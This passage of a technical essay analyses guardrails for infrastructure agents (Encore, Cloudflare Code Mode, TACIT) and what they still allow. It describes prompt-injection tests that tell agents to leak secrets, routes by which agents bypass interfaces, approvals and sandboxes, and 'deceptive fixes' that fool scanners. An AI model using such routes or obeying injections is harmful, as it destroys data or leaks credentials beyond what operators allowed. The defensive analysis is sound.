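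Default-deny rules answer Encore's objection in principle, because a strict enough allowlist would permit roughly the same infrastructure as Encore's constructors. Terraform users can also hide settings as Encore does, by writing a module, a reusable configuration that exposes only chosen inputs. A database module whose only input is a name is very close to *new SQLDatabase("orders")*, provided a policy also rejects databases created outside the module. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI driven infrastructure* recommends combining approved modules with mandatory policy checks, but says the result is only as strong as the boundaries teams configure.

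Encore's advantage over an allowlist is mostly that it saves work. The customer doesn't have to write and maintain the list, and the agent gets a compile error instead of a rejected plan. That may be worth paying for, but it is a smaller claim than the one about blocklists.

Encore makes the same criticism of AWS permissions, which it describes as constraints on a space that is open by default. That description is wrong because AWS denies access by default, so a narrow role for an agent is already an allowlist.

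### How often valid code is insecure

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) measured how often valid Terraform configurations written by models were also secure. The researchers gave seven models 17 tasks involving AWS storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. Each task came in six versions, with or without an example configuration and at three levels of security advice. Each model attempted every version five times, producing 3,570 configurations in total. The researchers ran Terraform's *validate* command on each configuration and scanned the valid ones with Checkov and Trivy. A configuration passed Checkov if it failed no checks, and passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or worse.

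When the prompts didn't mention security, none of the valid configurations from the three large commercial models passed Checkov in the main comparison, and only eleven passed Trivy. The most detailed prompts named the scanners' checks and the attributes needed to satisfy them. These are the results for the four models that most often wrote valid code:

| Model | Valid, all prompts | Valid code passing Trivy, detailed prompts | Valid code passing Checkov, detailed prompts |
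|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The validity figures are close together, but the Trivy figures range from almost none to almost all. A model's ability to write valid Terraform is therefore very weak evidence that its configurations are safe to apply.

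The Checkov column overstates the danger. The two most common failures were missing event notifications on storage buckets (583) and missing replication to a second region (534), and a bucket can be secure without either. Trivy's results are a better measure of danger, though they also include faults of only medium severity. The tasks included no databases, so the study didn't measure how often a model would write the second configuration above.

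Scanners can also help models repair their output. After one round of feedback, GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%. But some repairs remove the flagged fault without fixing the problem, and they fail further checks. *TerraProbe* (2026) is a framework for detecting these repairs, which it calls deceptive fixes.

People write insecure code too. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the same three scanners on 1,196 files that 12 model configurations had written for 100 tasks and on 634 templates written by people. Because small files have more findings per resource than large ones, Shaw compared files of similar size. The models' files had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human ones. The gap was widest, at 4.9 times, in files with a single resource, such as one bucket or one database, which are also the files a reviewer is most likely to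 approve without a close look. It narrowed to 1.4 times in files with twenty or more resources, where it was no longer statistically significant.

Shaw's headline ratio has a serious weakness, which the paper discloses. Of the 100 tasks, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open SSH port, so a model that complied was following instructions. Without those tasks, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. Only 15 tasks specified a function and left security entirely to the model, which is too few to establish what models do by default. A second classification of the tasks changed the ratio for that group from 4.01 to 2.50. Most of the files also failed schema validation, and even the frontier models passed only 27% to 35% of the time. Shaw therefore measures insecure code whether or not it is valid, while Vargas and colleagues measure only insecure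 code that is valid.

Both studies support Encore's account of the problem with Terraform, at least for models available up to mid-2026. Neither tested a typed interface like Encore's, so the argument for Encore's solution is based on the interface's design.

### What Encore's types still accept

Removing network settings from the database constructor doesn't remove every decision about exposure. Encore's March example includes an endpoint, an address at which the application accepts requests, for creating orders:

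```
api({ expose: true, method: "POST", path: "/orders" }, ...)
```

A month earlier, Encore (2026) had published the same endpoint with one more field:

```
api({ expose: true, auth: true, method: "POST", path: "/orders" }, ...)
```

The second version requires callers to log in, while the first accepts orders from anyone on the internet. Encore probably left out *auth: true* to keep the example short. But both versions compile, just as both Terraform configurations validate, so the compiler won't catch an agent that forgets the field and exposes the function that writes to the private database.

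Storage buckets have a similar setting. Encore's *storage objects* lists an optional *public* field, false by default, that makes a bucket's contents available to everyone. Encore's *Object Storage* reasonably uses it for profile pictures. Setting it to true on a bucket of customer receipts would leak data, but the type checker would accept it because the field is the same Boolean in both cases.

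SQL is the larger gap. The application sends queries to the database as text, and the compiler doesn't judge what they do:

```
await db.exec`DELETE FROM orders`;
```

This line is well-typed and the database permits it. Each service connects through a database role that may insert, update and delete rows in the databases it uses, as an ordinary application needs to. That role can't drop a table, but migrations run under an administrator role that can, and the platform applies them automatically on each deployment. An agent could add a migration containing *DROP TABLE orders*, and deletion protection would not stop it because it protects the database server, not the tables inside it. The table could be restored from the daily backups, which the platform keeps for seven days.

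Encore can require an administrator to approve any production deployment that changes infrastructure, including access roles. Adding a database would require this approval, but a migration that drops a table probably would not, since Encore describes infrastructure changes in terms of cloud resources and advises leaving code-only deployments automatic. The remaining control on such a migration is code review before the merge. Encore (2026) acknowledges that the reviewer still decides whether a change is safe to ship. Reviewers have less to read, because three lines of TypeScript replace several Terraform resources.

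### The agent must hold no other credentials

Encore writes that AWS credentials "never enter the picture" with its approach. This is true when, as the company describes, the agent proposes code and the platform's own role creates the resources. But an agent that finds an AWS key on the developer's machine can bypass the interface, as the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's command-line tool.

The developer's Encore login matters as well as any AWS keys, because developers who use Encore are normally logged in to its command-line tool, and an agent working in the same shell can run it. Encore's *CLI Reference* documents a command, *encore db shell*, that opens a database session in any named environment. The session is read-only by default, but the flags *--write*, *--admin* and *--superuser* raise its permissions. Another command sets up access to the environment's Kubernetes cluster, the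 system that runs the containers. What an agent could do with these commands presumably depends on the developer's role in Encore. Even if a team has removed every AWS key, an agent could still be able to empty the production database without a merge or a review.

The agent's code also acquires permissions once it is deployed. TypeScript doesn't prevent it from importing Amazon's own library and calling AWS from a running service. An access policy limits what it can do there. According to Encore's *Security and control, built into every environment*, the platform works out which resources each service uses and gives the service's role only the permissions for those.

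Encore bases least privilege on what the code uses, which can be more than the task needs. If the agent writes a notification service that reads the whole users database, the platform derives permission to read all of it. An administrator sees the new permission if the team has turned on approval for infrastructure changes. Otherwise, the agent in effect requests access by writing code that uses it, and the platform grants the request.

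### The platform's defaults must be sound

When an interface leaves out a setting, whoever chooses the default makes the decision. An agent that forgets to specify encryption gets an unencrypted database in Terraform but an encrypted one in Encore. Encore's interface is safer because Encore chose secure defaults. If Encore had put its databases in a public subnet, the same typed declaration would expose every customer's data, and no agent could correct it.

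Customers have to judge these defaults largely from documentation and the resources that appear in their own cloud accounts. Encore had not yet completed a SOC 2 Type I audit, in which an outside auditor examines the design of a company's security controls, and was targeting the fourth quarter of 2026. The platform also holds a role that can create and change resources in the customer's account, so a fault in the platform could affect many applications at once, whereas a bad Terraform file usually harms one.

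Administrators can also override the defaults after deployment, in Encore's dashboard or the cloud provider's console, and Encore deliberately preserves changes made in the console. If a colleague opens the database to the internet there to debug something, the next deployment won't close it, and the agent's code won't show that it is open.

### The price in flexibility

Encore covers SQL databases, message topics, scheduled jobs, object storage, caches and secrets, on AWS or Google Cloud, for applications in TypeScript or Go. That is enough for many web services. A team that needs a graph database or a specialised data-processing service has to create it outside Encore, and whoever does so is again using Terraform or the cloud API with a credential.

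Encore also fixes some choices for the resources it supports. SQL databases must be PostgreSQL. All databases in an environment share one server, and the team can't switch between ordinary RDS and Aurora after creating the environment. People can adjust instance sizes, backups and similar settings in the dashboard, but with Terraform the agent would have done that work.

Encore's later advice reflects these limits. Its November guide recommends Terraform in an automated pipeline with short-lived credentials when a platform team maintains infrastructure separately. For agents that must call cloud APIs directly, it recommends credentials that work only in a sandbox, an isolated account with no production systems. It also lists reviewed modules and templates alongside typed declarations as ways to constrain an agent, a position much more favorable to Terraform than the March essay's.

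The bucket's *public* field shows why an interface like this is hard to keep small. Applications need to publish profile pictures, so Encore added a Boolean, and the agent regained the ability to publish everything else in a bucket. Each time a customer requests a setting like this, Encore can refuse and send the customer to another tool, or it can add the parameter and rely on something other than the type to control when an agent may use it.

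## Cloudflare's Code Mode: typed code over a whole cloud API

Cloudflare hosts and protects websites and runs their domain-name (DNS) services. It gives agents its whole API, whereas Encore limits them to a small interface. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, an agent writes a program that may contain dozens of requests, and Cloudflare's software runs it in a sandbox.

Cloudflare describes Code Mode as writing code against a typed SDK, but its documentation doesn't describe any step that checks the program against the types before it runs. The types mainly help the model write correct calls. The sandbox and the permissions the user grants limit what the agent can do.

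### From tool calls to programs

*Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) introduced the method. An agent ordinarily calls MCP tools one at a time and reads each result before calling the next. In Code Mode, Cloudflare's library fetches the tools' schemas and converts them into a TypeScript interface, with the tools' descriptions as comments. The model reads the interface and writes a program that calls its functions. The program runs in an isolate, a small JavaScript runtime that starts in milliseconds and is discarded after one use. Only what the program prints goes back to the model.

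For a server that searches code and documentation, the library generated types like this one:

```
interface SearchAgentsCodeInput {
  query: string;
  page?: number;
}
```

The conversion can't make a type stricter than the schema it was generated from. Another tool on the same server had a schema that declared no fields, so its type accepts any object.

Varda and Pai report that agents can handle more tools, and more complex ones, when they write code to call them. They suggest this is because models are trained on code from millions of real projects but only a small set of contrived tool calls. This is plausible, but they publish no measurements. Writing code also has an advantage that is clear without an experiment. When one call needs the result of another, the program passes the data directly, whereas an ordinary agent has to read the first result and copy the relevant part into the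 next call.

### Two tools for 2,500 endpoints

Cloudflare's API has over 2,500 endpoints, or separate operations, and a TypeScript interface for all of them would be far too long for a model to read. In February 2026, in another post called *Code Mode*, Carey instead announced an MCP server that covers the entire API with two tools. The *search* tool runs a program against Cloudflare's OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of every endpoint. The *execute* tool runs a program that can send requests to the API.

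Both tools have the same input schema, an object with one required string named *code*. MCP's type check therefore accepts any string, even one that isn't a program.

In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a web server from DDoS attacks, which flood a server with traffic. The agent learns from Cloudflare's documentation that it needs DDoS rules and a web firewall. It then calls *search* with a program that picks out the relevant endpoints. Simplified, the program looks like this:

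```
async () => Object.keys(spec.paths).filter(
  path => path.includes("/zones/") && path.includes("rulesets")
)
```

A zone is a domain together with its settings. Carey's fuller version returns ten operations, so the model reads those short entries instead of the whole document. A second search program looks up the kinds of ruleset a zone can have and finds the names for DDoS protection and the managed firewall.

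The agent now switches to *execute* and lists the rulesets the zone already has:

```
async () => {
  const r = await cloudflare.request({
    method: "GET", path: `/zones/${zoneId}/rulesets`
  });
  return r.result.map(ruleset => ruleset.phase);
}
```

Both kinds of protection already exist, and a fourth program fetches their details. The four programs send three read-only requests to the API. Carey writes that the agent can then change the rules' sensitivity, but the printed example ends before the agent changes anything.

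### What the 1,000 tokens measure

Cloudflare promotes the server mainly for how little room it takes up in a model's context window, the text a model can take in at once. The server's README, which Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server* reproduces, compares four ways of describing the API to a model:

| What goes into the context | Tools | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The raw OpenAPI document | none | about 2,000,000 |
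| One tool per endpoint, full schemas | 2,594 | 1,170,523 |
| One tool per endpoint, required parameters only | 2,594 | 244,047 |
| Code Mode | 3 | about 1,100 |

According to both Carey and Cloudflare's documentation page for the server, Code Mode uses two tools and about 1,000 tokens. Carey's claim that this saves 99.9% of the tokens needed for the full schemas is correct.

The comparison covers only the tool definitions, which the model receives before it starts work. The agent also uses tokens for the programs it writes and the results it reads. The server caps each result at about 6,000 tokens, so one long search result can take up more than five times as many tokens as the definitions. The 1.17 million figure also assumes a design that few people would choose. Before this server, Cloudflare offered separate servers for individual products, each with a limited set of tools. None of these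 figures measures how often an agent makes the correct call.

### Do the types constrain the program?

Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference* describes the TypeScript declarations as "shown to the model". The library then formats the model's answer as a function and passes it to the software that runs the isolate. Cloudflare's description lists no step between building the module and running it.

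The model writes JavaScript, not TypeScript. As of version 0.1.1 of the library, the default prompt explicitly asks for JavaScript to prevent errors from TypeScript syntax in the sandbox, according to the release notes relayed by NewReleases' *github cloudflare/agents @cloudflare/codemode@0.1.1*. Cloudflare could still add a type check, because a compiler can check JavaScript against TypeScript declarations, but its documentation doesn't describe one.

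Some versions of the library check arguments at run time. If a developer defines the tools with AI SDK, a common TypeScript library for building agents, Code Mode checks each call's arguments against the tool's schema before running the tool. The framework-independent provider, the version for the TanStack AI library and the browser version skip this check. For the browser version, the reference page explicitly says that the schemas produce declarations for the model and don't validate anything at run time.

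For Cloudflare's own API, even a compiler would catch very little. An early prototype of the server, whose source Glama lists, gives the model a request function with these options, among others:

```
method: "GET" | "POST" | "PUT" | "PATCH" | "DELETE";
path: string;
body?: unknown;
```

Cloudflare has archived the prototype, according to Glama's *Cloudflare MCP*, but the current library gives search-and-execute servers a request function with the same fields. The method must be one of five values, but the path can be any string and the body can be anything, so a request that misspells a path or deletes the wrong record still fits the type. The model can look up the detailed schemas in the OpenAPI document, but the request function's type doesn't include them.

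Users can get the detailed schemas back by adding *codemode=false* to the server's address. The server then registers a separate tool for each endpoint, with an input schema derived from that endpoint's parameters. These tools take up about 244,000 tokens. Cloudflare intends this option for clients that run Code Mode themselves.

ngrok's *Use MCP Gateway with Code Mode* describes another design, in which software generates TypeScript declarations from the tool schemas and can type-check the agent's script before running it. This would be useful for programs that make several changes. For example, an agent might move a website to a new server by deleting the old DNS record and then creating a new one, but misspell a required field in the second request. A type check would reject the whole program, and the old record would stay in place. Without it, the program deletes the old record before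 the API rejects the new one, and the website has no address until someone notices and fixes it.

### Which part stops a DNS deletion?

Consider an agent whose user wants a DNS record for a new service. The agent wrongly concludes that the record for the company's online shop is out of date, and sends this program to *execute*:

```
async () => cloudflare.request({
  method: "DELETE",
  path: `/zones/${zoneId}/dns_records/${recordId}`
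})
```

The types don't stop the DELETE request, because DELETE is one of the five allowed methods and the path is typed as a string. They may even have helped the agent write the request correctly.

The isolate doesn't stop the deletion either, which goes through *cloudflare.request*, the one route to the API that the isolate provides. The isolate has no file system and blocks direct connections to the internet, so the program can't send customer data to a stranger's website.

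Varda and Pai's design gives the program a binding, an object that can already make authorized calls. The host, the software outside the isolate, holds the credential and adds it to each request. The program can't read the credential but can still use it, so the deletion reaches the API with valid authorization and goes through.

Only the user's authorization can stop this request. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* states, "Code execution does not replace authorization." When someone connects an agent to the server, Cloudflare asks which permissions to grant and limits the credential to those. If the user didn't grant permission to change DNS, the API refuses the deletion.

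In this example, though, the user wanted a new DNS record and so had to grant some permission to change DNS. If that permission also covers deletion, nothing stops the request. Crane had the same problem at PocketOS, where he needed a credential for domains but Railway didn't offer one limited to that purpose.

A refusal can also lead to a broader permission. When a call fails because the connection lacks a permission, the server asks the client to authorize again with that permission added (Glama). This is convenient when the user forgot to grant a permission the task needs. But an agent that tries an unwanted deletion can trigger the same prompt, and the user then has to realize that the original task didn't need the added permission.

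### What the sandbox protects

Unlike the PocketOS agent, a program inside Cloudflare's isolate can't search a disk for tokens or run curl. But the isolate doesn't restrict the agent's own command line. Some users also create an API token and put it in their client's settings, where a coding agent on the same machine may be able to read it.

Varda and Pai claim that with bindings the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". This is true of the credential behind the binding. But Cloudflare's *Build a search and execute MCP server* warns developers to keep secrets out of API results, because the program can read those results. For example, a program allowed to call an operation that creates and returns a new key will receive that key.

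The network block has a similar gap. The prototype's instructions to the model include an example that uploads a Worker, a program hosted by Cloudflare. Workers can normally connect to the internet, so an agent with permission to deploy them could publish a program with the network access that its own isolate lacks. The user would have to withhold that permission to close the gap.

### One program, many deletions

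The main worry about Code Mode is that a program can make many permitted calls before a person, or even the model, sees the result of any of them. Here is a program that an agent might write to clear out old test records:

```
async () => {
  const list = await cloudflare.request({
    method: "GET", path: `/zones/${zoneId}/dns_records`
  });
  for (const record of list.result) {
    if (record.name.includes("test")) {
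      await cloudflare.request({
        method: "DELETE",
        path: `/zones/${zoneId}/dns_records/${record.id}`
      });
    }
  }
}
```

The name latest.example.com contains "test", so the program deletes that record too. Every request is well-typed and permitted. An agent that made the calls separately would have read the list of names before deleting anything, and might have noticed that latest.example.com did not belong in it. Here the model never reads the names, because Code Mode saves tokens by keeping such lists out of its context.

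Code Mode also makes confirmation prompts less informative. With a separate tool for each endpoint, a client could allow reads automatically and ask the user to confirm deletions. With Code Mode, both reach the client as calls to *execute*. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard*, a control for MCP servers that the company is rolling out in private beta, assigns each tool a risk tier, with searching for issues in the lowest and bulk deletion in the highest. A tool like *execute* doesn't fit this scheme well because it can both read and delete.

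Code Mode doesn't increase the total damage an agent can do, because the agent could send the same requests one at a time with the same permissions. But separate calls leave more chances to stop the agent partway. The library lets a program run for 60 seconds by default, which is long enough to make many deletions.

A better reply is that a reviewer can read the program. Carey calls the code "a compact plan", and reading a dozen lines is easier than judging forty separate requests. A careful reviewer might well object to `includes("test")`, but the program doesn't list the record names, so the reviewer would have to realize unprompted that it also matches "latest". Having one program return the matching names and a second delete the ones the user confirms would be safer. An agent can work this way, but Code Mode doesn't require it.

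### Pausing a program for approval

Cloudflare has since added an approval step for developers who build their own agents with its library. A developer marks a method as requiring approval, as Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* does for a method that creates GitHub issues. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains what happens when a program reaches such a method:

1. The software records the method and its arguments, then aborts the program before the call takes effect.
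2. A user approves or rejects the recorded call.
3. After an approval, the same program starts again from the beginning. The software answers the calls that have already succeeded from its log, so they don't happen twice.
4. The software makes the approved call, and the program continues until it ends or reaches another call that needs approval.

If the second run makes different calls from the first, perhaps because the program depends on the time of day, the software stops it with an error. This check matters for safety as well as reliability, because without it the program could delete something other than what the user approved.

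Since July 2026, the library's search results have also shown the model which methods need approval, according to Cloudflare's *Agents SDK reduces MCP schema conversion, adds exposure controls for MCP* (2026).

The approval step would stop the DNS program at its first deletion. But the user would see only the call's arguments, which for a DNS deletion may be just two identifiers. The user couldn't spot latest.example.com unless a developer looked up the record's name. With forty matching records, the user would also have to approve forty deletions separately, and people tend to stop reading such requests long before the end.

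Rejecting a call ends the program but leaves its earlier changes in place. The library has a separate rollback function, which works backward through the log and reverses each call for which the developer has written a reversal. Reversing a DNS deletion takes some planning, because if the call received only the record's identifier, the reversal can't recreate the record unless the developer's code saved its contents first. Railway's soft deletion doesn't require the customer to plan for this.

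When developers connect a whole API through the library, it creates one method per operation and always adds a general *request* method. If they mark only the deletion method as requiring approval, a program could apparently still send the same deletion through *request* without approval.

Servers that use the *search* and *execute* pattern don't have this approval step. The August 2026 version of Cloudflare's guide to building one still states that the library provides no durable approval for individual requests inside *execute*. Cloudflare's own API server follows the same pattern, and its README covers permissions in some detail but mentions no approval of individual requests.

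The guide tells developers to enforce any approval in the host's request function, which adds the credential and sends each request on to the API. A simple rule there could look like this:

```
request: async (options) => {
  if (options.method === "DELETE") {
    throw new Error("This agent may not delete anything");
  }
  return sendWithCredential(options);
}
```

The sandbox is most useful here because the isolate has no other way to reach the API, so no program can get around the rule. However, customers of Cloudflare's hosted server can't edit its request function, so they would need to run their own server to add the rule. The rule would also have to cover more than deletions, since an agent can take the shop offline with a PATCH request that points its DNS record to the wrong address.

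## TACIT: permissions written into the types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a research system from the Swiss university EPFL. The agent writes its programs in Scala 3, and TACIT runs a program only after it has compiled, unlike Code Mode as Cloudflare documents it. In TACIT, a type records both what kind of data a piece of code handles and which permissions the code can use.

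The design addresses a gap in access policies. A policy may let an agent read a file of API keys and send text to the cloud-hosted model that powers it. The keys leak if the agent copies the file into its next message to the model. A sandbox doesn't prevent this either, because it has to allow both operations.

TACIT is an MCP server. The agent passes its program as a single string to a tool named *execute_scala*, so the MCP schema is as loose as the one for Cloudflare's *execute*. The server gives the string to the Scala compiler. If the compiler finds an error, the agent gets the message and can try again. Otherwise the server runs the program, which can access files, run commands and use the network only through TACIT's library.

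### Capabilities as values

In a TACIT program, a capability is an ordinary object that the agent's code can't forge. This function receives a FileSystem capability and uses it to write a file:

```
def saveResult(fs: FileSystem^, text: String) =
  val f = fs.access("result.txt")
  f.write(text)
```

Code can't open a file unless it holds a capability that allows it. The idea dates from the 1960s, and earlier capability systems enforced it while the program ran. Scala's capture checking, an experimental compiler feature, does part of that enforcement at compile time. The caret in `FileSystem^` marks the object as one the compiler should track.

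Suppose a program contains the small function `(s: String) => f.write(s)`, which takes some text and writes it to the file f. An ordinary type checker would record only that the function takes a String and returns nothing, which Scala calls Unit. The capture checker gives it this type:

```
String ->{f} Unit
```

The braces hold the capture set, the capabilities that the function might use. In general, T^{c1, ..., cn} is the type of a value of type T that may use any of the capabilities c1 to cn. The set is an upper bound, so it includes every capability the function uses and may include some it doesn't. When code puts a capability inside another object, the compiler adds the capability to that object's capture set, so it remains visible in the type.

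A function with an empty capture set is pure, and its type has a plain arrow, as in String -> Unit. TACIT requires a capability to write a file, contact a server or print, so a pure function can only compute a result. The compiler accepts a smaller capture set wherever the program allows a larger one. In symbols, T^{A} is a subtype of T^{B} whenever A is a subset of B. The reverse doesn't hold, so a program can't pass off a function that writes files as a pure one.

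### A wrapper for secrets

The administrator lists the files and folders that contain secrets. A program that reads one of them gets a Classified[String] instead of a String. It can't take the text out of this wrapper, but it can apply functions to the text through a method named *map*:

```
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The type T -> U allows only pure functions, so the program can trim the secret text or search it for a date, but it can't pass *map* a function that sends the text somewhere. The result comes back in a new wrapper. If the program prints the wrapper, the agent sees only "Classified(****)", while the user sees the actual text through a separate output.

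Some tasks require a language model to read secret text. Odersky and colleagues treat the cloud-hosted model behind the agent as a possible attacker, so it must not see that text. TACIT therefore provides a function, *chat*, that sends wrapped text to a second model, which the company trusts and can run locally, and returns the answer in a wrapper. In the paper's main example, an agent compares classified contracts and has the second model summarise the differences, without seeing any of the text itself. The types ensure that the second model receives no capabilities, but they can't ensure that its server deletes the text afterwards, so the operator has to arrange that.

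### Permissions that end with their block

A program requests a capability for one block of code:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  println(access("README.md").read())
}
```

The capability is valid only between the braces. A program might try to keep it by returning a function that reads the file later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/project") {
  () => access("README.md").read()
}
later()
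```

The compiler rejects this program because the returned function has the file-system capability in its capture set, and the type of the block's result can't refer to a capability that exists only inside the block. If the agent runs several programs in one session, a permission from one doesn't carry over to the next. Crane's Railway token, by contrast, was still valid when an agent found it in a file.

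However, the agent can ask again, because its own program calls *requestFileSystem* and names the folder. The block stops a permission from spreading through the code, but it doesn't determine which folders the agent may request.

### The safe subset of Scala

Ordinary Scala has features that would let a program bypass this tracking. A type cast, for example, tells the compiler to treat a value as a different type, so a program could use one to relabel a file-writing function as pure. TACIT therefore accepts only a subset of the language, called safe mode. Safe mode excludes unchecked casts, annotations that silence the checker, and reflection, which lets a program look up and call other code by name while it runs. Agent code may call global functions only if they are also safe.

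Safe mode allows exceptions, because dividing by zero or running out of memory can cause one almost anywhere. An error message could contain part of a secret, so TACIT catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap as Classified.

All this relies on the compiler, the library and the software that runs the program. If the compiler can't confirm that a library module is safe, the programmer can still mark it as safe but must verify it by other means. The type system behind capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but safe mode still needs its own.

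The first public software also fell short of the design. In March 2026, lampepfl's *TACIT*, the EPFL laboratory's README for the code, stated that the software enforced the subset by scanning for forbidden patterns, and that the project planned to move to the compiler's safe mode. Such a scan is a blocklist and has the weakness that Encore criticises in Terraform scanners. A later README, which Glama's *TACIT* reproduces, keeps the scan but lists safe mode as on by default.

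### One program that compiles and one that doesn't

Suppose a user wants a summary of a confidential incident report. This program produces one:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val report = readClassified("secrets/incident.txt")
  val request = report.map(text => "Summarise this: " + text)
  val summary = chat(request)
  writeClassified("secrets/summary.txt", summary)
}
```

*readClassified* returns a Classified[String]. The function passed to *map* only joins two pieces of text, so its capture set is empty and *map* accepts it. *chat* takes the wrapped request and returns a wrapped summary, and *writeClassified* writes wrapped text to a classified file. All the types fit, so the server runs the program.

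The next program is a shortened version of one that an agent wrote during the experiments:

```
requestFileSystem("secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
  key.map { k => println(k) }
}
```

Printing requires a capability named `IOCapability`. The function inside *map* uses it, so the function isn't pure. The compiler reports that it found the type `String ->{x$1} Unit` where it required `String -> Unit`. Here `x$1` is the compiler's internal name for the printing capability. The server doesn't run any of the program, so it never reads the key.

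An agent can correct the "maybe" in a DeleteVolume request and still delete the volume, but correcting this type error requires removing the leak.

### The secrecy test

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a sample software project containing a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, some of which required work on the secret files, and combined each with 10 prompt injections. Some injections were notes or code comments that told the agent to print secrets. Others imitated system messages, faked an error that only a credential would fix, or supplied Scala code for reading the files.

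In another 11 tasks, the user was the attacker. In five of these the user asked for secrets directly, and in six the user gave a pretext, such as an administrator needing to replace credentials in an emergency. Each model therefore went through 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in wrappers and once with the secrets as plain strings. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

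| Secure trials | Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 with injections | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 11 with a malicious user | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
| All 131 | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |

Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper, but without it Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. The researchers argue that the types are useful even for a well-trained model like Sonnet, which resisted every injection unaided, because companies will soon run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, and even rare mistakes will then be likely to cause serious damage. That seems right for credentials, since a single leak is enough to compromise a key.

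A system that leaked in 2% of trials would still get through 131 trials without a leak about 7% of the time, so the perfect score isn't proof by itself. The argument from the types is a stronger reason to trust the wrapper, and the trials mainly show that the software behaves accordingly. The attacks in the paper targeted the model, and none of those it describes exploits a bug in the experimental capture checker. The researchers also exclude side channels. For example, a pure function could take longer when a secret begins with one letter than with another, and an agent that measured the delay would learn something about the secret.

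The wrapper didn't hinder the legitimate tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Sonnet's large gain may be an artefact of the setup, because with plain strings the model often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

### AgentDojo and the one successful attack

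The researchers also ported AgentDojo to TACIT. AgentDojo is a public prompt-injection benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, the chat service Slack and a travel agency. They ran 963 injection trials on each of two models for which CaMeL, another prompt-injection defence, already had published results.

One attack on TACIT succeeded, in the travel domain with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. The user wanted to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the answer contained the attacker's text. Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring, because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. This is reasonable, though a user might follow the planted recommendation, and the types don't distinguish honest reviews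 from planted ones.

The purity rule may not fully explain the other results. In this port, functions that read emails, messages or reviews return Classified values, so the model that writes the program doesn't see the injected instructions. A second model reads them inside the wrapper. But according to the port's prompt, side effects inside *map* run immediately, and the agent should put them exactly where they are meant to run. The port therefore seems to let a function inside the wrapper send money or delete a file, which the main design forbids. If so, much of the protection came from hiding the injected instructions from the model that writes the program.

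The researchers describe the share of user tasks completed as comparable to CaMeL's:

| Tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Calling the results "comparable" is generous, because with o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate was 28.5 percentage points lower on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. However, CaMeL failed almost every travel task with Gemini.

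### Does writing Scala make agents less useful?

τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench) simulates customer service at an airline and a retailer. The researchers compared agents that used ordinary tool calls with agents that wrote Scala, and averaged ten runs per task.

| Tasks solved | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
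| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scala did better in all six comparisons. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the structured results and the compiler's error messages. They give no error margins, so the smallest differences could be noise, but there is no sign that Scala made performance worse. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five bugs.

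Compile errors were rare. Depending on the model and domain, agents had to retry between 0.32% and 7.93% of their τ²-bench programs, and those programs needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Many of the errors had nothing to do with security, such as failing to handle a value that might be null, or writing "$50" in a string where Scala treats the dollar sign as the start of a variable name. Compiling usually takes less than a second, so most of the delay comes from the model writing its next attempt.

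Setting up TACIT takes more work. Someone has to write typed functions for every tool the agent needs. These came to a few hundred lines for each τ²-bench domain. The shared code, about 1,000 lines, requires a programmer who knows capture checking.

### Checks that still happen at run time

The compiler decides less than the phrase "permissions written into the types" might suggest.

| Condition | When TACIT checks it |
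|---|---|
| A function applied to a secret uses no capability | Compile time |
| A capability doesn't leave its block | Compile time |
| Arguments have the declared types | Compile time |
| A path lies inside the requested folder | Run time |
| A network host is on the allowed list | Run time |
| A command is on the allowed list | Run time |
| A file counts as classified | Run time |

The library identifies folders, hosts and commands by strings. The compiler can't distinguish a request for "/project" from a request for the whole disk, so the library has to compare the names against lists while the program runs. This is an ordinary access check, and its value depends on who writes the lists.

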